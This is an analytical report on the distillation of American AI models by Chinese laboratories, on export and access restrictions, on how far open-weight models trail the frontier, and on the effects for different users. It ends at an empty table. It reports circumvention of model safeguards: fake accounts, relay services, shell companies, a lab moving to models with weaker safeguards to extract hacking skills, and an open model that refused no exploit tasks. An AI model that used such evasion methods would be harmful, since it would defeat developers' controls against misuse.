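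According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers and saved exchanges for training. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One of these came from a user who thought Moonshot's Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu. Anthropic considers this user likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a relay that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect conversations.

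### How strong are the accusations?

Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. China's Ministry of Commerce says the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

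Copying can be quick, which weakens the ministry's other implied argument, that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to have been copied from them. The Stanford team trained its student model in under half an hour, and Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, calling the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is a common technique. Anthropic agrees, but objects to doing it covertly, with fake accounts and against its terms. SenseTime later appeared on Anthropic's list.

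Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because it competes with these laboratories and has long supported export controls. It says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, request data and, in some cases, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff, but outsiders can't examine most of this evidence.

Anthropic's accusations have some outside support. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Their list included StepFun, which isn't among the seven companies Anthropic named, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

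The best independent evidence comes from Chinese documents. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job ads and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output for training. This strongly suggests that some training of this kind is happening, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts.

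### How much training data is 28.8 million exchanges?

Anthropic doesn't give the length of the exchanges. If the average answer, including any visible reasoning, was 2,000 tokens long, the June letter describes

28.8 million × 2,000 = 57.6 billion tokens

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for the main round of supervised training that turned its base model into R1. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used about 940,000 for its Tülu 3 models. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled 4 billion tokens. The answers Alibaba reportedly collected would total about 14 times that. Even if Alibaba had thrown away nine answers in ten, it would have kept 5.8 billion tokens, more than the estimate for DeepSeek.

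Collecting the answers would also have been cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, 57.6 billion tokens would cost about $1.4 million, not counting the prompts, and a relay may well charge less. But 57.6 billion tokens is only about 0.4 percent of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek V3.

The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. A coding assistant may need 50 exchanges, most of them short, to finish one task. If all of Alibaba's exchanges were like that, they would amount to 576,000 tasks, and at 500 tokens an answer the total would fall to 14.4 billion tokens. Relays also mix distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests, so some of the exchanges may have been unrelated to training. But on almost any reasonable assumption, there was enough data for a serious round of training.

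### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

Anthropic says the rapid progress of the labs it accused depends "in significant part" on American models. In July the White House went further, alleging that Moonshot had used Fable to create Kimi K3, a model capable enough to set off a fall in US technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's September report only partly supports this. In it, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, but says the campaigns it traced targeted its Opus models, and that the vast majority of customer requests in the ten-day sample went to Opus.

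*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before adding restrictions. There are good reasons to think it may contribute "less than Anthropic suggests". DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, with reinforcement learning and no collected examples of reasoning, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The base model had probably picked up some ChatGPT answers from the web, as DeepSeek later acknowledged, but that is very different from a campaign to collect answers through thousands of accounts.

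ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*), and Anthropic hasn't accused it of doing so. It still became one of China's leading AI developers. But it reportedly accepted slower progress as a result, which suggests its managers thought distillation helped. ByteDance also has more money to spend on chips than most of its competitors.

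Chips remain a limit for everyone else too. Guyot (2026), in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, concludes that distillation cuts some costs but doesn't remove the shortage of computing power. The Brookings Institution, which Just Security cites, says large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get near the frontier with far less computing power.

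Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, probably saves Chinese laboratories months of work on particular skills, especially coding, but they had to build strong models before it was much use to them. A better estimate of the time saved would require training the same base model with and without the collected answers. Alibaba could do that for Qwen, but it has no reason to publish the result.

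### Why brief access can have a lasting effect

A block that worked 29 days out of 30 would badly disrupt a programmer in Shenzhen who relies on Claude for her daily work, but it might hardly affect a laboratory collecting Claude's answers, because the laboratory can keep them and reuse them for every model it trains. At Alibaba's reported peak rate, a laboratory could have collected 800,000 exchanges, as many as the examples DeepSeek had for R1, in less than seven hours.

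This is also why distillation tempts lawyers to treat access to a model as a kind of export. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, warns that Chinese developers can "lock in gains" from each generation of American models they distil. If they release the weights of the models they train this way, anyone else can build on those gains.

The answers become less useful over time. Once a student model is as good as Opus 4.6, more of Opus 4.6's answers won't help it much, and the lab needs a newer teacher model. Blocking access for a year would therefore hurt the lab more than blocking it for a month.

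AI laboratories can also gain a lasting benefit from ordinary coding help. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Such help can speed up a competitor even if no answers enter its training data, so a company that stopped all distillation would still be helping rival laboratories if it couldn't keep their engineers from using its models.

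### Can developers prevent it?

Developers look for coordinated activity across many accounts, because a single request for help with data analysis looks harmless. They share what they find with other companies, check the identity of suspicious customers and make the model's answers less useful for training, mainly by revealing less of its reasoning.

Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, its newer safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data, according to EconoTimes. The safeguards blocked harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, though some developers had to change their software. This is a big improvement if these results hold up, but even 1 percent of 28.8 million exchanges is 288,000, nearly twice what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The Stanford team needed only 1,000 well-chosen examples.

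A laboratory can also switch to a model that is easier to copy. Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Even if Anthropic protects its newest model quite well, it can lose much of the benefit if a slightly worse model, its own or a competitor's, remains easy to copy.

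## Which models can people use when access is refused?

People in China who can't buy Claude or GPT can use Chinese models, which the developers sell to them directly and for much less. Anyone can also download the weights of many of these models, and no company or government can take the copies back. In late 2026, the best downloadable models were about five to seven months behind the best American ones at hacking, the skill with recent comparisons. They were further behind on long programming jobs than on exam-style tests.

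### How open weights spread

Developers usually publish a model by uploading its weights to a sharing site such as Hugging Face, an American platform. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and never used Zhipu's API. Zhipu therefore could not refuse CAISI access or read its prompts.

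Other people then post copies on other sites, often in modified form. Some compress the weights so that the model needs less memory. Others train the model further for a particular language or job, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, after checking that it could reproduce Zhipu's published scores on two tests.

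Few people can run a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 at home. It has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An Nvidia H200, a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, holds 141 gigabytes. Just storing the model would take five H200s, and operators normally use servers with eight.

Most users therefore pay a company to run the model for them, and it needn't be connected to the developer. Epoch AI, an American research organisation that compares models, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 through the American hosting company Fireworks, and GLM-4.7 through another, Together. If DeepSeek closed its own API, its customers could move to such a host. Fable's users had no such option in June. A hosting company can also turn customers away, but they can try another.

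### Can anyone restrict a model after its release?

A government could order sharing sites to delete a model and hosting companies to stop serving it. This would make the model harder to find and more expensive to use, especially for people without their own chips, but it wouldn't affect copies already on private computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. In the United States, such an order would need a legal basis other than ordinary export controls, which exempt published material.

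Developers can still attach licence terms to open-weight models. Epoch AI sorts these models into "unrestricted" and "restricted use", and puts Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in the restricted group. The restriction is mild, since a company only has to display the model's name, and only if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Meta went further with Llama 3.2 in 2024, when it denied people and companies based in the European Union the rights to the versions that can process images.

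A location clause like Meta's can keep a model out of a large company's products, because the company has lawyers and risks losses if it breaks the licence, but the clause does little to stop a freelancer who already has the file. Developers can choose stricter terms for their next model, but they often can't change the terms for one they have already released. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, is expressly irrevocable for users who comply with it.

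Users of open-weight models depend on developers continuing to publish weights, and Chinese companies don't publish them for every model. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, so its users could lose access much as Claude's users can.

### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI measures how far open models trail American ones by finding the older American model that a new open model matches on an index of many benchmarks, then counting the months between their releases. From January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, between GPT-5.1 (149.7), from November 2025, and GPT-5.2 (153.7), from December. The margins of error are several points wide, so a gap of four months could easily be three or six.

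CAISI reached a slightly larger figure in July with its own tests. It found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, was about as good overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. DeepSeek similarly estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

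The comparisons from late 2026 cover only hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking skills, on which Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so a downloadable model matched Mythos 5 on these ranges about five months after Mythos 5 launched.

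| Measured by | What the test covers | Open model | Position of the closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many general benchmarks | Best open models since January | Varies by month | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Software, science, mathematics and hacking | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | 4 months |
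| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | Not tied to one model | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level with Mythos 5, from June 2026 | About 5 months |

These organisations used different tests and still got fairly similar answers, which makes the range of four to seven months more believable than any single figure. However, the two overall comparisons predate GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the American models that came out in the autumn. AISI found in December that the hacking gap had "broadly held", but the gap in other abilities may have changed.

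A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent for hacking, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. American models had improved unusually fast that spring, so being a few months behind meant a larger difference in ability than it would have a year earlier.

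The US government's June order kept foreigners from using Mythos 5 because of its hacking abilities, but by November anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which did about as well on AISI's ranges. Results on three simulated networks don't measure every hacking ability, and neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Restricting one model can only delay access to such abilities while other developers are catching up, though the delay gave defenders who had Mythos time to find and fix flaws.

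### Exam scores and long jobs

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, shown as percentages in the table, show how much the gap depends on the task. GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. SWE-Bench Verified asks a model to fix reported problems in public software projects, and PortBench asks it to rewrite whole command-line programs in another programming language.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
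|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (single fixes) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (attack code) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The Chinese models were about as good as Opus 4.8 on the science questions. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 passed nearly twice as many of the hidden checks as GLM-5.2. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

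This may be partly because GPQA and SWE-Bench Verified are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data and developers know which skills they test. CAISI keeps PortBench private. The best models also score above 90 percent on GPQA, which leaves little room to show differences between them.

Long jobs also magnify small differences between models. Suppose a programming job has 50 steps, and a model that gets one wrong can't recover. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 61 percent of such jobs (0.99^50), while one that gets each step right 97 percent of the time finishes about 22 percent. On a test of single steps, these two models would score almost the same. Real models can often notice and fix a mistake, so the true effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

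AISI found something similar in July. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.5 on 70 short hacking tasks, but it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a smaller and older Claude model, on a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the same attack, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or had trouble keeping a long plan going. AISI also considers its evidence from multi-step attacks weaker because it had fewer of them to test.

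A programmer in Shenzhen who mostly asks for explanations and short pieces of code would probably notice little difference between GLM-5.2 and Claude, but she would notice a bigger difference if she wanted a model to rewrite a large program overnight.

Someone who wants attack code may get more from GLM-5.2 than from the American models, even though GLM-5.2 is weaker. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers can't do that. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards.

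### Is DeepSeek 14 or 60 times cheaper?

In mid-June 2026, Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.48, according to Gordon. That makes Fable about 14 times as expensive. But Sureka's *Washington export curbs on Anthropic models lift competitive pressure from Chinese AI* summarises a Financial Times article from the same week that puts DeepSeek's price at 87 cents and the ratio at roughly 60. If Fable cost $50, the ratio would be about 57.

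The lower DeepSeek price is exactly a quarter of the higher one. DeepSeek was most likely selling V4 Pro at a 75 percent discount, which only one of the articles counted. If so, 14 is the ratio of the list prices, and 57 is closer to the ratio of the prices customers were paying.

Opus 4.6 is also a better comparison for V4 Pro than Fable is, because V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6, according to Gordon. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6, which is 7 times DeepSeek's list price for V4 Pro and 29 times its discounted price. A Chinese customer who buys Opus through a relay might save nothing by switching to V4 Pro. At a tenth of the official price, Opus costs $2.50, which is less than V4 Pro's list price, provided the relay really delivers Opus.

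Output prices can be a poor guide to what a task will cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, and much of the bill for a long task is for cheap cached input. AISI paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, or 85 cents per million, compared with an output price of $25 per million. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

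AISI also compared what models cost, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about two and a half times as much as the open model GLM-5.2, at $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. These figures therefore show DeepSeek's price advantage only for work it can do reliably.

Failures cost money too, because someone has to notice them and try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, then on average

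cost per completed task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose an American model costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a Chinese one costs 30 cents and succeeds 40 percent. If a program can check the result for free, a completed task costs $3.75 with the American model and 75 cents with the Chinese one. If an engineer has to spend $20 worth of time on each check, those costs rise to $28.75 and $50.75.

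In this example the two cost the same when each check costs $2.40, which is three minutes' work for someone who earns $48 an hour. Cheap models therefore suit jobs such as sorting customer emails, where mistakes are easy to spot or don't matter much. They're worse value for code that a senior engineer has to review line by line, and a lower price doesn't help if the model can't do the task.

Running a downloaded model still costs money. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, eight rented H200s cost about $17,500 a month. The same money would buy 5 billion output tokens from DeepSeek at its list price. Very few small businesses need that many a month, so running the model themselves makes sense mainly if they have secrets to protect or can't risk losing access.

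### Did the June order push customers towards Chinese models?

Several commentators expected the shutdown of Fable and Mythos to help Chinese developers. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that it would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Lo (2026) predicted in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that most foreigners who couldn't use the best American models would switch to "good enough" Chinese ones. Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the first trading day after the order, but the company had also just released GLM-5.2, which gave investors another reason to buy.

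The usage figures people cited at the time come from OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many developers' models. Gordon reported on 16 June that the four most popular models there in the previous week came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. According to figures in Sureka's summary, four of the top five models in the first two weeks of June were Chinese, and among the top 20, Chinese models processed twice as many tokens as American ones.

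Nearly all of this usage came before the order of 12 June, so Chinese models were already ahead on OpenRouter by then. The figures therefore can't be used to tell whether anyone switched because of the order. That would require the Chinese share for the weeks after 12 June and again after Fable returned on 1 July. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the order, because GLM-5.2 came out within days of it and might have attracted customers anyway.

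OpenRouter is also only one platform. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and OpenRouter doesn't count that traffic. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most. Counting tokens also favours cheap models. If Chinese models handled twice as many tokens at a fourteenth of the price per token, customers would still have spent seven times as much on the American ones.

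Fable's users could go back to Opus 4.8, so a sudden move to Chinese models would have been surprising. The order may have mattered more to companies and governments planning for the next few years. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that they would "definitely be exploring" models from outside the United States. Decisions like that take months, so they wouldn't show up in a weekly ranking.

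Lo reports that Goldman Sachs stopped its Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic's models in April, and JPMorgan Chase did the same in June, both because of a strict reading of Anthropic's terms. Those bankers needed a replacement, but Lo doesn't report which models they used instead.

### Could Beijing limit foreign access?

Foreign customers who switch to Chinese models may also face restrictions from the Chinese government. In the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The Reuters report relies on three unnamed people. Two of them said the talks covered both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future models.

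Legal experts had discussed a similar idea in May, at a meeting summarised in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Under their proposal, developers could publish basic tools after a simple filing but would need a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive models would stay private or inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes later talks about adding such controls to China's catalogue of restricted technologies, and mentions industry warnings against making them too strict.

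The proposal that followed was much milder than the experts' idea. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register before they license a listed technology for use abroad or transfer its ownership to a foreign buyer. The draft leaves out technology that is already public, so it wouldn't recall any released weights.

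*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a large model would be on the list if its training took more than 10^26 operations, if it has more than 2 trillion weights, or if it ranks in the world's top ten. The United States used the same 10^26 threshold in its abandoned control on model weights. Models trained on what the Chinese government calls "core data" would be banned from export whatever their size.

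Using a listed model from abroad wouldn't count as exporting it. A spokesperson for the commerce ministry said that the controls don't cover API access, apps and other online services. They would cover installing the model on a customer's servers abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as the difference between using a service and transferring the technology behind it. American lawyers make much the same distinction when they argue that remote use of Claude isn't an export.

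Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use a closed Alibaba model that is on the list. The bank could send requests to Alibaba's API without a licence. If it wanted to run the model on its own machines to keep customer data private, Alibaba would need a licence from Beijing. The bank could avoid this requirement by downloading an open model that is already public.

Developers could still publish new weights. The spokesperson said open-source releases would get licences automatically, more or less on filing. According to a social media account quoted by Stan and linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by 22 October. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that people could already download GLM-5.3 that week. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

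The proposal has so far done little to reduce what foreigners can use. But it would require Chinese developers to ask permission before releasing their strongest models, and officials could later stop approving those requests automatically. The draft would ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that finds software flaws. General-purpose models are getting better at both tasks, so future Kimi or GLM models might be harder to publish.

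## Are the restrictions only a minor inconvenience for Chinese users?

The restrictions are probably a minor inconvenience for a programmer in Shenzhen who loses her Claude account, since she can usually regain access to Claude or switch to a Chinese model within a few days. A small company that builds its product on an American model can lose more from outages than it gains from the model. Large technology companies still buy American models openly. Chinese AI laboratories seem to suffer more from losing chips than from losing accounts.

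### Who thinks the effect is small?

Some early reactions to Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule came close to calling the restrictions minor. *Anthropic's China ban seen as low impact* (KrASIA, 2025) reported that analysts expected "limited impact" on AI development in mainland China and that people were still reaching Claude through relays. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked in China for 15 years, told AFP that "the immediate commercial effect may be modest" because American providers already faced barriers there and the affected companies were choosing Chinese models anyway (TRT World). Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, argued that the ban would not stifle the country's AI industry, though it relied partly on Reddit comments.

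These claims are narrower than they look. Cook was talking about immediate sales, and the analysts were talking about a whole national industry, which can do well even while account suspensions cause serious trouble for many of its programmers. The Decoder qualified its claim, saying that Anthropic's rule might start to matter in China once American chips allowed much larger training runs than Chinese chips did.

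The claims also date from before Anthropic began checking identities, when Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips abroad. By November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* was describing limits on computing power and on access to American models tightening at the same time.

### Does the argument hold together?

The argument for "minor inconvenience" is that Chinese users can still get the real American models, in the quantity they need, through affordable unofficial routes, and that Chinese models are good enough for everything else. On this view, losing official access changes little.

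Two separate arguments support the view that the restrictions are only a minor inconvenience, and either would be enough. A company may be able to get everything it needs through relays and subsidiaries, or a Chinese model may meet its needs. To show that a restriction really hurts a user, one has to show that both the unofficial routes and the Chinese substitutes fail to meet that user's needs.

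Unofficial routes clearly exist. Wired's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese social media filled with first impressions of Fable 5 as soon as it came out. But these routes are unreliable for individual users, who often report that Anthropic suspended them without warning despite their precautions. The routes also depend on a model being on general sale. A relay can pool hundreds of ordinary accounts, but Mythos 5 went only to approved organisations, which have little reason to resell it. Outsiders did get into Mythos in April, but a single break-in doesn't give Chinese users regular access.

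It is harder to dispute that access is affordable, since relays often charge far less than the developers do. The objection is that other people are paying part of the cost, including developers that sell flat-price subscriptions and victims of card theft. If developers stopped this, the discounts would shrink, but many customers could probably still afford the official price, so smaller discounts would be a weak reason to expect them to give up access.

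Buyers who use relays may not get the real model. Audits have found many relays whose answers are worse than the official version's, and a buyer can't easily tell. Getting enough usage is less of a problem, at least for well-organised buyers, since Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba.

Zilan Qian told Wired that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and that in coding "you can obviously tell the gap". Benchmark comparisons suggest a somewhat shorter delay. Programmers' behaviour supports Qian. They put up with sudden suspensions and let strangers read their code to use Claude, which they presumably wouldn't do if a Chinese model were just as good, although some may simply like the relays' prices.

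Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would ignore the uncertainty that the restrictions create. A company that could lose access to a model at any time has to plan for that, even in years when it keeps access. After the June shutdown, *第一时间解读:Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务* (Zhao, Chen and Yu, 2026), a note from the research firm Gartner, advised Chinese companies' chief information officers to build systems that don't depend on a single model. That is sensible advice anywhere, but following it means testing every new feature on two models instead of one.

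### The individual developer

The argument that the restrictions are only a minor inconvenience is strongest for individuals. A freelance programmer can change tools in an evening, and she loses a few dollars of prepaid credit if her relay disappears. Her work may also contain little worth stealing.

She would miss Claude mainly on long programming jobs, where Chinese models are further behind. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told Wired that they preferred Claude for writing code and were eager to try each new version. So the restrictions do affect her, but mostly by wasting her time and irritating her. They are a more serious problem if she handles clients' confidential code, because the operator of a relay can read it.

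### The small software business

The Information's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* describes the co-founder of a Beijing start-up whose access to Claude Code suddenly stopped in April 2026. He didn't know whether the new identity checks had caused this. He switched to OpenAI's Codex over the weekend, although OpenAI doesn't officially serve China either.

Losing Claude may have been only a minor inconvenience for him, because his staff used it to write software. If it had been answering customers' questions inside his product, the customers would have noticed the loss before he did.

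Suppose a small company in Hangzhou runs such a product on an American model that it buys through a reseller. The figures here are assumptions, chosen to show how the costs interact:

- The arrangement is worth $400 a month more than the company's best alternative, before counting outages and checks.
- Each month there is a 10 percent chance of an outage, which costs $3,000 in refunds, lost sales and repairs.
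- Staff spend $200 worth of time a month checking the model's quality and the reseller's bills.

expected net gain = $400 − (0.10 × $3,000) − $200 = −$100 a month

The Hangzhou company can't buy officially, so it should compare the reseller with whatever else it can get, probably a Chinese model. The $400 then has to include the value of better answers as well as any difference in price. A company that could buy officially, such as one in Singapore with no Chinese owners, could instead treat the $400 as the reseller's discount from the official price.

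The company may not realise that it's losing money. It comes out $200 ahead in nine months out of ten and loses $2,800 in the other, when there is an outage. If outages in different months are independent, it has about a 28 percent chance (0.9^12) of getting through a year without one, which would leave it $2,400 ahead. With one outage, it would lose $600 over the year.

Any one of the changes in this table would reverse the result.

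| Change, with everything else the same | Expected result per month |
|---|---|
| No change | −$100 |
| The chance of an outage falls from 10 to 5 percent | +$50 |
| An outage costs $1,000, because the product can switch to a Chinese model | +$100 |
| Checks cost $50, because software does most of the work | +$50 |
| The arrangement is worth $600 before outages and checks | +$100 |

With the other figures unchanged, the company breaks even if the chance of an outage is about 6.7 percent, or if an outage costs $2,000. The switch to a Chinese model is probably the most realistic improvement. A decent Chinese model makes an unreliable relay safer to use, so Chinese models complement relays as well as compete with them.

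The calculation leaves out the risk of a leak. If there is a 1 in 500 chance each month that the reseller leaks the company's code or customer records, and a leak costs $50,000, the expected loss is another $100 a month. That would cancel the $100 a month that the company makes with a Chinese model in reserve. Nobody knows the real chance of a leak, and the company might never find out about one.

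### The large technology company

Large Chinese companies may still have official access to American models. ByteDance buys OpenAI's models from Microsoft in its own name, and OpenAI and Google have supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Claude is the main model from a big American developer that these companies can't buy openly, and staff at Ant and ByteDance reportedly used it anyway.

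Some of the restrictions come from Chinese companies. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code after reports that the tool contained hidden code that could flag users in China or linked to Chinese laboratories, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the code was an experiment from March meant to stop account abuse. If the reports prompted Alibaba's ban, Anthropic's detection work kept some users away without Anthropic having to close their accounts.

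The large companies have easy access now, but they could lose it. If Microsoft changed its policy or Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, small, scattered relays could hardly replace what ByteDance buys from Microsoft. ByteDance would then have to rely on its own models. These are good, so losing access might slow its programmers more than it hurt its business.

### The AI laboratory and the military contractor

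A laboratory's need for American models depends on how much it learns from them. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the American agencies that accused six Chinese developers of distillation in September called it "the core — not merely a supplement" of the developers' strategy. That is probably too strong, because distillation works well only when the model being trained is already capable. If it were right, losing access would be a disaster for these laboratories. The agencies also said the developers had been extracting answers since at least late 2024, so whatever restrictions were in force hadn't stopped them.

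Restrictions on computing power look much more serious. On 18 November 2026, three days after the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips, Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company's next models would probably take longer to train (ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026)). Companies don't usually volunteer bad news to investors, but Tencent could also be using the rule to excuse delays that have other causes.

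Wei Sun of the market research firm Counterpoint Research thinks companies whose main business is AI models, such as Zhipu and Moonshot, will face the most pressure. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its next model, and Alibaba plans to train its next one on Chinese chips. Sun thinks DeepSeek may cope better because it designs efficient systems and already uses some Huawei chips (EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026)).

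The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that rented chips abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News. If a laboratory lost a third of its chips and trained the same model on the rest, a four-month training run would take six months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the laboratory could train a smaller model, make its software more efficient or buy more Chinese chips.

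Chinese laboratories have a good record of adapting. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concluded in April that they were working around hardware limits rather than being held back by them, citing DeepSeek as its example. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), written a few weeks later, said the controls had left China with a "large and growing" deficit in computing power. Both can be true, since a laboratory that produces an excellent model with few chips might have produced a better one with more. Neither publication could take account of the November rule.

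The restrictions take little away from a Chinese military contractor's most secret work, because a careful contractor presumably wouldn't send secret designs to Claude even if Anthropic sold to it officially. Anthropic could read them, and so could the operator of any relay the contractor used. The contractor can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines instead. The restrictions may matter more for ordinary programming and the analysis of public documents, where it has less to hide and would benefit from a stronger model.

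The table compares unofficial access for the first two users with the mixture of official and unofficial access that the others have.

| | Individual developer | Small software business | Large technology company | AI laboratory or military contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
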